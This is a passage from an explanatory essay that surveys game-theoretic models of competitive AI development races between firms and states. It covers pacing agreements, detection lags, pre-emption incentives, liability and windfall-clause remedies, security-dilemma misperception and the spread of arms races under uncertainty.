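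When the risk is between 33% and 67%, the short race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67% it is a trust game, because being safe is the best reply to a safe competitor. But until the risk reaches 78%, a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe competitor still does better by being unsafe. Adding teams widens the range of risk in which unsafe development spreads against the common interest, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

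In long races, the model can produce the opposite problem, with safe behaviour spreading even where the risk is so low that developers would earn more by hurrying. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking there. This advice does not apply to a disaster that would harm everyone, because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. In the main model a setback harms only the developer that caused it, and even the version with shared setbacks leaves out the public.

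These results come from a game in which every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied the same game with developers connected in networks. Arranging developers in a regular grid made almost no difference. When a few had far more connections than the rest, unsafe development became less common under almost all conditions, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that a regulator might influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected firms.

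### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

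At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard never falls, and usually grows, as the leading firm gets further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

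A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. When two firms advance together, each firm's profit therefore rises at rate α − β. If they start level at the threshold, they can pace by advancing together at speed *g*, which carries no risk.

Because the hazard can grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the changing one does. Two comparisons then determine the outcome:

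- Racing together instead of pacing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of both firms' profits. Pacing is an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at least this large.
- A firm whose rival always races gives up more by slowing down, because it loses (1 − *g*)α of its own growth while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Endless racing by both firms remains an equilibrium unless the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

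With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the present value of each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current profit rate, at a discount rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

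The middle row is Fudenberg and Koh's example and works like a trust game. Both firms would gain about 16% if both paced, but neither can secure that gain alone. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 instead of 0.345 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing and speeds up again once the rival has caught up. A grim trigger can sustain pacing because the threat to race forever is credible.

In the first row, no threat can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races sets the frontier itself. It gets at least 0.435 whatever its rival does, which is more than it would get from pacing.

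If racing added ten percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth, they would agree to pace only once the effective hazard reached about 10% a year. The threshold is this high partly because the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, however many people it harms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would be more willing to pace.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. But lowering the hazard can backfire, as it also can in Stafford and colleagues' model. With the cutoffs above, reducing a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 makes permanent pacing impossible, so two firms that could have avoided disaster would race until it happened.

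Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth. Beyond a certain distance, firms keep racing even if they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

So far, we have assumed that each firm immediately sees what the other does. In practice, AI companies have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, the time between when a firm changes its conduct and when its rival finds out. A new model stays hidden for a fixed period and produces profit and risk only after its release.

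A firm that breaks the truce can now race unseen for the whole lag. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but cannot close the gap because both firms have the same top speed. The cheater keeps a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag until a disaster ends the race.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers are as before, pacing holds only if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time. One unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only 0.09. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can hold however long the lag is, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival did not punish it for racing.

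A firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. It can no longer cheat in secret, but its rival no longer has to fear that it will. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart, slow detection can even make endless racing self-enforcing, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone.

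The assumption that an AI model is harmless until its release is doubtful, since developers could lose control of a system they use only internally. Cheating would then be less attractive, because the cheater would face the danger sooner, but its rival would be exposed to a risk it could not see.

### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

Greater danger favours restraint in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a model of pre-emption, which means acting first so that the rival cannot. Two countries are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

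- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *H* is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each country.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deployment.

The leader expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*H* − *I*, and the follower expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*H*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading:

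(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out because it is the same for both countries. Suppose *V* is 50, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing.

| Harm to each country | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| 400 | −50 | −80 | 30 |

In both rows, a country deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". When the harm is 200, the region covers every value of AGI between 12.5 and 62.5. When the harm is 400, it extends to 112.5. Greater harm therefore leaves the incentive to deploy unchanged but widens the range of values at which countries deploy at an expected loss.

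Greater danger can speed up the race if each country believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If a country puts its own chance of building AGI without a catastrophe at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it expects leading to also reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That adds 20 to the advantage of leading if the harm from a catastrophe is 200, and 40 if it is 400. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

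Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race for an AGI with negative expected value. In their model, this happens when the market is large enough. Dziuda's explanation, which resembles Tan's, is that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not that firm caused it. But according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the same model implies that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to caution. One side's restraint can therefore help even when firms would race at an expected loss.

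### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan's first remedy is a liability that only the deploying country bears, so that it does not cancel out. The country would deposit money before deployment, since there may be nobody left to collect it after a catastrophe, and would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that a liability of twice the harm to each country (400 in the example with a harm of 200) would make the leader deploy only when the two countries together would benefit.

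Tan accepts that no country or company could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends liability mainly for severe but survivable disasters. The deposit is this large partly because Tan's formula charges the liability only if the AGI proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance here, whereas the proposed rule takes the deposit after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 80 would deter as much as a 20% chance of losing 400. More basically, nobody could easily hold and keep a deposit from the United States or China.

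The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of the profits from AGI. If the follower received half the value, leading would bring no advantage and nobody would accept the drawbacks of deploying first. In the example, the follower's share must be at least 44% to remove the suicide region, or 47% if the harm is 400, so a token payment would do little.

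Competitors might accept such a clause before they know who will win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models this choice and finds that a clause agreed before a clear leader emerges can often make development safer and raise every firm's expected payoff. A country that already expected to win would have less reason to sign. Military power is also harder to share than profits, because a country that gave away half of a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have one.

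### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan describes a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. But the two models lead to the same conclusion when the rival is certain to race, because the shared cost then cancels out in the RAND model too.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each, and that if one country waits, its rival may wait too. With a harm of 200, waiting is better than deploying, which has an expected loss of 10, if the chance that the rival also waits is above 75%. With a harm of 400, that chance only has to be above 37.5%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again when the rival's decision is uncertain.

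A rival is more likely to deploy regardless if it is close to finishing, cannot see that the other side is holding back, or expects the winner to take everything. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59%. This is below the 75% needed in the first example, although the 90% chance for a single rival would be enough. The assumption that a rival will deploy regardless is weaker for two leading developers that can observe each other and still have years of work ahead.

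The prize may also be less concentrated than Tan assumes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, points out that most models of AI races assume the winner takes all. It argues that shared safety testing or profit-sharing could make development less competitive.

Tan also assumes that a country's restraint has no effect on the probability of catastrophe, even though safety improves with research time in the same model. If one country's restraint let the other take longer and raised the chance of a safe AGI from 80% to 95%, the follower's expected loss would fall from 40 to 10 when the harm is 200, which is no worse than leading. When the harm is 400, the follower's expected loss would be 20 and the leader's 50, so following would be better.

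Whether restraint lowers total risk depends partly on who shows it. A leader that slows down delays the most dangerous systems until a rival catches up, which takes longer if rivals depend on copying the leader's work. For this reason, a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model may slow down even against a rival that never does, provided the hazard is high enough. A laggard's restraint has no direct effect on the frontier, but it may give the leader time to be careful. Restraint achieves least when an equally capable and equally careless rival would finish the same system at almost the same time.

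People in the industry often assume that rivals will not slow down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. These statements fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each firm would pace if the other did. They are weak evidence about what any particular rival would do, because a company that wants to race also benefits from saying that its competitors will never stop.

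AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, and Tan regards this as consistent with the suicide region. But two firms would also behave this way if they were in a trust game and had settled on racing, or if they thought the danger was small.

The same rivals may also move from one kind of game to the other. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race early on, because a leader that knew its rival was years behind could safely wait. Near the end, the same monitoring could lead a laggard to deploy an unsafe system by showing that it was about to lose. If both sides expect this final sprint, the threat of racing later deters less because racing will come anyway. Restraint may then break down much earlier. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that coming second is still worth something when the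 race is nearly over.

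## What a rival is believed to want and to be able to do

Monitoring shows an actor what its rival has done so far. To decide whether to hold back, the actor must also predict what the rival will do next, using its beliefs about the rival's aims and abilities.

### The belief that makes restraint pay

In the trust game, a player gets 3 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the average payoff is 3*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 50%.

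For any trust game, let *R* be the payoff for mutual restraint, *L* for racing alone, *M* for mutual racing and *Z* for being left behind. Restraint pays if

*p* > (*M* − *Z*) / [(*M* − *Z*) + (*R* − *L*)].

An actor loses *M* − *Z* by trusting a rival that races, and *R* − *L* by racing against a rival that holds back. The table shows how the threshold moves when only one payoff changes.

| Change | Rival must be restrained with a probability above |
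|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Being left behind is worth −3, not 0 | 80% |
| Racing alone is worth 2.75, not 2 | 80% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 6, not 3 | 20% |
| Mutual racing is worth 0.25, not 1 | 20% |

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) considers the fear of being exploited the strongest of these influences. In a stag hunt, a hunter who will starve without food today may chase a hare even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb argued that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

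Some planners leave mutual restraint out of the options they compare. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

The threshold applies to what the rival will do, which may differ from what it wants. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates the two by giving each player a type, meaning aims that its rival cannot observe directly. A "normal" player has the payoffs of a trust game, while a "bad" player always races. Suppose a government is 80% sure that its rival is normal, but thinks that even a normal rival has only a 60% chance of holding back, because fear may lead it to race. The chance of restraint is then 48%, and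 the government should race. If both players choose at the same time, mutual racing is always an equilibrium in this model, however well disposed they are.

Moving in turn makes restraint rational at a lower level of trust, provided that the second player can see what the first has done. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first player should show restraint if the rival has more than a 33% chance of being normal, because a normal rival will respond with restraint. If a normal rival mistakes restraint for racing 10% of the time and races in response, the threshold rises to 37%. If it makes this mistake more than a third of the time, the first player needs more confidence that the rival is normal than it would if both moved at once.

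### Two ways of misjudging a rival

An actor can mistake a cautious rival for a hostile one (a false alarm) or a hostile rival for a cautious one (misplaced trust). In the basic trust game, an actor that races because of a false alarm gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3 if the rival keeps holding back, and 1 if the rival notices and races too. An actor that holds back because of misplaced trust gets 0 instead of 1.

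An actor's mistaken belief that a rival is hostile is harder to correct than mistaken trust. If the actor races and its rival races in reply out of fear, the rival does what the actor expected of a hostile one, so the actor has no reason to think it was wrong. An actor that trusted a hostile rival will usually find out, though perhaps too late to catch up.

Jervis built a model of conflict around each error. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for a course on American foreign policy, puts them side by side:

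- In the spiral model, one side punishes the other in the false belief that this will improve its behaviour. The other side becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first side concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder.
- In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions in the false belief that they will satisfy the other. The other side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first side finally stands firm, the other takes this for a bluff and may go far enough to start a war.

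The spiral model calls for conciliation and the deterrence model for firmness, so a government that applies the wrong one makes matters worse. A government faces this choice when it decides whether to keep export controls on chips. If the rival is racing mainly out of fear, keeping the controls may convince it that its fear is justified. If the rival wants to dominate regardless of what others do, lifting them gives it more chips to race with.

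The course notes list several conditions that favour firmness. Concessions are most dangerous when the other state knows its aims are larger than it admits, because it will then read any concession as weakness. Some aggressors sincerely think of themselves as victims, and conciliation may be safer with them. Concessions also do more harm when the other state's claims are illegitimate, when it is strong enough to believe that its threats produced the concessions, and when the resources conceded help it take more later. Advanced chips are such a resource, because a state can use them to build AI that strengthens its economy and army.

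These conditions are hard to apply because the rival's real aims are what is in dispute. According to an article about Israel and Iran on the political science site Good Authority, most scholars accept that both models explain why wars break out, but the literature offers little guidance on when each is likely to dominate.

### Why defensive measures look hostile

The security dilemma is the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, an army that can defend a border can often attack across it. Much of AI also has both defensive and offensive uses. A system that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's software.

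Jervis describes two mistakes that make the dilemma worse. A government may fail to see that its own arms alarm others, and it may fail to see that others arm because they are alarmed. These mistakes reinforce each other. A government that assumes its rival knows it is peaceful will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation with aggressive plans had cause to fear it. By this reasoning, any Soviet protest against the treaty was evidence that the Soviet Union had such plans.

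One explanation is psychological. According to the course notes, leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe circumstances forced it on them, and assume the other side knows this. Another explanation is nationalism. Schoolbooks and public debate leave out the harm a country has done to others, so its citizens see foreign grievances as unprovoked malice. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, adds that statesmen know how hard it is to read other governments but generally believe their own intentions are clear. He would expect every government to have an office that reconstructs how its adversaries see the world, but he finds that governments rarely make the effort.

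A government that overlooks the dilemma considers how much weapons cost but not how its rival will react to them, so it believes that having more weapons is the safe choice whenever it is in doubt.

Correcting these mistakes would not remove all suspicion. Even a rival that understood a government's present aims perfectly would have to consider that the government's leaders might change their minds or lose power, and that their successors would inherit any lead it had built. Suspicion is also sometimes justified. Jervis warns that people who are very alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as British leaders did with Hitler.

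### When mistrust is reasonable

The political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to show that a spiral does not require any psychological error. A state may rationally race because it suspects its rival is hostile, even though both would have preferred restraint. But Kydd also concluded that states usually have good reason to mistrust a rival. Such spirals are probably a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller share when states are better informed.

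Suppose, for example, that 20% of states are hostile and always race, while the other 80% are peaceful and have the payoffs of the basic trust game. Each state receives an intelligence report about its rival's type that is right 90% of the time. A state told that its rival is hostile should put the chance of this at 69%, so it races. In about 25% of the pairs where at least one state races, both states are peaceful. If the reports are right 99% of the time, that share drops to about 3%.

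Even in the first case, a state that gets an unfavourable report is right to race, although it will be wrong about its rival 31% of the time. Kydd's conclusion depends on how common hostile states are. If only 2% were hostile and reports were still 90% accurate, a state that got an unfavourable report would be just 16% sure that its rival was hostile, and it should normally ignore the report.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that tragic conflict need not be rare when the same two players meet again and again. In their repeated game, the players take turns to move first, and each sometimes mistakes the other's restraint for racing. The result depends on whether a player knows that its rival has misread it:

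- If both know about every misreading, a player that meets retaliation can excuse it and try again. Two normal players eventually learn each other's type and settle on restraint.
- If misreadings are private, the player sees only that its rival has started to race for no apparent reason. It loses trust and races in turn, and the two may never return to restraint.

The danger remains as misreadings become rarer, because governments take each false alarm from a better intelligence service more seriously. Suppose a player is 80% sure that its rival is normal. If it misreads restraint as racing 10% of the time, a single report of racing lowers that confidence to 29%. If it misreads restraint only 1% of the time, the same report lowers it to 4%.

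The players in this game care only about the present round, so none of them will accept a small loss now to find out whether the rival would return to restraint. More patient players might escape the trap. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that misreadings are more likely where actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations, and AI projects are similarly hard to observe. Governments also keep their assessments of each other secret, so most misreadings are private. A few hostile actors can also make observers suspicious of all the others.

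### What knowledge of capabilities does

An actor may be sure of what its rival wants and still not know how far the rival has got. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such ignorance makes a race safer. In their model, where the highest score (capability minus safety level) always wins, they compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

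| | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own strength, only weak teams are tempted to gamble, but even a strong team cuts corners when it knows that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the second row. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everything about each other are safer than teams that know only their own strength.

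Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the exception is much wider. They keep most of the model but make the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two scores and on a number, *m*, that they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the highest score always wins.

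Learning about a rival's capabilities can make competition safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change the result, while states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless decisiveness is above about 6.

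Decisiveness (*m*) matters so much because it determines how much a state in a close race can raise its chance of winning by lowering its safety. If a state is level with its rival and lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when *m* is 10, but only to about 52% when *m* is 1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would be useful at first and dangerous later. Tan has a similar fear that monitoring could provoke a final sprint. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate each of the four combinations of gap and secrecy with one historical race, but they chose the races to fit their model, so the races do not test it. They also admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they infer it from how confident the participants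 sounded. Confidence is a poor guide to decisiveness in AI, because companies have commercial reasons to sound confident. If hype leads governments to think that a race is more decisive than it is, they will take risks that gain them little.

A false belief about capabilities can be worse than either knowing them or not knowing them. In the version where the highest score always wins and enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.6. If it overestimates the rival and thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If it underestimates the rival and thinks its lead is 0.9, it chooses 0.9, and a laggard that sees the mistake can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.3.

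A state also has more reason to cut corners on safety if it believes its rival is careless, because losing to a careless rival is worse. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the state's own safety level is 0.8. If the rival's safety level is also 0.8, winning is worth 0.8 and losing 0.4, a difference of 0.4. If the rival's is only 0.4, losing is worth 0.2 and the difference grows to 0.6. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a state that dreads a disaster takes more risks against a rival that does not. They assume that democracies dread disasters more than autocracies do, which is questionable, but the result requires only that the state believe its rival is careless.

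### Stopping when the rival might never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that are unsure both what a rival has done and what it wants. Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. Each firm's progress again raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but the hazard comes only from advancing the frontier. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard ends and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

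Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. If its rival has stopped, a firm should continue only while the rate at which its own progress raises its profits exceeds the hazard. For example, suppose that rate is 50% per unit of time, and the hazard starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 40%. The hazard reaches 50% after about 2.3 units. Both firms stop there, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

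This is still later than the firms would like. If each firm's progress also reduces the other's profits at a rate of 25%, their joint profits grow at only 25%, and under a binding agreement they would stop after about 0.6 units. Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and never beyond the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival had just stopped level with it.

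#### The cost of a detection lag

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the hazard continues because its rival is still racing. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

With faster detection, the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second. They therefore race past the point where they would have stopped under perfect observation, each hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot approaches zero as the average detection lag does. This is because a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the profit it can make during one lag, while in every further moment of joint racing both firms lose a substantial part of what they would keep by stopping.

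Their main numerical example describes a very dangerous technology. The hazard is constant at 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50%. Under perfect observation both firms would stop immediately. As multiples of a firm's current profit rate, the outcomes are worth:

- 10 if both firms stop at once;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
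- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does.

Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that endless racing can be an equilibrium here only if the average lag exceeds 15 units. Two firms that trusted each other to act rationally could therefore avoid endless racing even with very slow monitoring.

#### Three zones of trust

Fudenberg and Koh next remove the firms' trust in each other. Each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops, and its rival knows only the probability that it is rational. The "crazy" type also covers a firm that sincerely thinks the danger is small, since it would behave the same way.

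Rational firms can now stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when the news arrives. Stopping first usually takes more trust. If the average lag is 2 units, the example has three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Low: below 9%** | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| **Intermediate: 9% to 17%** | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever |
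| **High: above 17%** | Stopping immediately is an equilibrium, and endless racing by two rational firms becomes unlikely as trust grows |

In the high zone, if each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time. The intermediate zone resembles the ordinary trust game. In the low zone, even two rational firms race until disaster.

These thresholds are far below the 50% in the basic trust game because the example makes racing very deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the trust needed to make stopping first worthwhile, even with instant detection, would rise from about 5% to 13%. A firm that doubted the danger would therefore need more trust before stopping first.

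#### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

One might expect better monitoring to help at every level of trust. But in this model it can destroy an agreement to stop together before it makes stopping first worthwhile. Suppose that each firm has about an 8% chance of being rational:

| Average detection lag | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Above 2.3 units** | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever |
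| **0.56 to 2.3 units** | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| **Below 0.56 units** | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

A firm that has agreed to stop at a set time can cheat by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is crazy, waiting for proof gains the firm 0.44, the difference between racing forever and stopping alone. If the rival is rational and has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger until the proof arrives. The firm then loses 5.9 if proof takes 4 units of time to arrive on average, but only 3.1 if it takes 1 unit. With the 4-unit lag, even an 8% chance that the rival is rational is enough to make the firm stop on time. With the 1-unit lag, an 8% chance is too low, so both firms wait for proof and neither stops.

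If detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first without an agreed date, because it won't have to wait long for a rational rival to follow. But with the same 8% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 30% even if detection is instant.

This does not mean that governments should prefer slow monitoring, because at low trust it only makes a joint stop possible, and the firms may still race forever. But a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm if nothing else changed. More trust helps however long detection takes. In the example, a 20% chance that the rival is rational is enough to take the firms out of the low-trust zone at any detection speed.

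All these results assume that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that remains at the level the frontier has reached. A firm then compares the growth of its profits only with the additional risk from going further, because it faces the existing risk whether or not it stops. With the first example's growth rates of 50% for profits and 40% for the hazard, neither firm would ever stop. A higher hazard can prolong such a race, since firms that expect to lose everything soon have little left to protect.

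The assumption that firms cannot restart is also strong, because an AI company that pauses keeps its staff, chips and models. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, a rival's threat to resume could keep them racing beyond the point where they would otherwise stop, but could also hold them to an agreement to stop much earlier.

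## How one side's hostile commitment spreads

A government that would rather avoid a race may still join one because it fears that its rival will race, or that its rival is afraid of it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a few hostile governments can draw all the others into an arms race this way.

### How fear of a few makes everyone arm

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither does, both get 0. A government that arms alone gains *µ*, and a government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses *d*. Arming also has a cost, *c*, which each government knows only for itself. It includes money, the other things the leaders could have done with that money, and any moral reluctance. A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability *p* should arm if

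*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*µ* + *pd*.

Suppose that *µ* is 0.1, *d* is 0.9, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. About 11% of governments have a cost below 0.1 and arm whatever their rival does. The others know they have at least an 11% chance of facing one of these, which makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.19. That raises the share that arms to 21%, which frightens governments with slightly higher costs into arming too, and so on. The rounds in the table are steps in the governments' reasoning and take no time.

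| Round of reasoning | Share that arms, costs from 0 to 0.9 | Share that arms, costs from 0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 14% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% |
| 4 | 38% | 20% |
| Final | 100% | 25% |

In the middle column every government ends up arming, although in 79% of pairs neither would have armed against a rival it knew to be restrained. Making hostile governments rarer doesn't prevent this. Even if *µ* is only 0.01, so that about 1% of governments arm whatever happens, all the rest still arm too.

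The process stops at 25% in the last column because a quarter of the governments have costs above 0.9 and would stay unarmed even if they were certain that their rival was arming. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every cost is below *d*. Under that assumption, arming can still stop spreading if few governments have low costs. Suppose costs run from 0 to 0.9 but cluster near the top, so that the share of governments below any given cost is the square of what it would be if costs were spread evenly. Then 1.2% arm whatever their rival does, and the spread can stop at 1.6%, though everyone arming is also an equilibrium.

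The fear spreads through governments only slightly less inclined to arm than those they are afraid of. Andrew Kydd's model of mistrust has just two types of state, greedy and peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström point out that its peaceful states have no reason to arm if greedy ones are rare enough.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon called it farfetched that two states in a trust game would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. Baliga and Sjöström agree for cases where payoffs are known, since their result requires both sides to be unsure of the other's costs. Openness by one side can be enough for both to hold back. If one government's cost is publicly known to be above 0.19, that government can safely hold back despite an 11% risk, and any rival with a cost above 0.1 can then do the same.

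Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that one side's toughness provokes the other's when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back down. Covert sabotage of an AI project fits the first case better than open war between nuclear powers does.

### What talk can do

Baliga and Sjöström find that unenforceable promises can prevent most arms races in their model, although such promises achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, and so seems to have a reason to say whatever sounds most peaceful.

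The solution depends on governments in the middle of the range, which care most about knowing what their rival will do. With costs from 0 to 0.9, the following behaviour is an equilibrium:

| Cost of arming | Share of governments | Message | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 17% | Dove | Arms whatever the rival says |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | 33% | Hawk | Holds back only if the rival also says "hawk" |
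| Above 0.45 | 50% | Dove | Holds back only if the rival also says "dove" |

Two hawks can trust each other because the governments that always arm pretend to be doves, so speaking harshly shows that a government is not one of them. Once the hawks have identified themselves, most of the remaining doves are harmless, and fear stops spreading.

With talk, both sides hold back in 36% of pairs, compared with none without it. If every cost is below *d*, that share slowly approaches 100% as governments that always arm become rarer. For example, it is 81% when the highest cost is 0.8 and *µ* is 0.001.

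However, talk leaves a sincere dove unarmed against a lying rival in 17% of pairs in the example. Baliga and Sjöström compare such rivals to Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to keep. Governments may also ignore each other's messages, which is always an equilibrium. And if the advantage of moving first is so large that most governments would arm even against a restrained rival, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again and talk is useless. People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage are describing something close to that case.

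### Attacking before being overtaken

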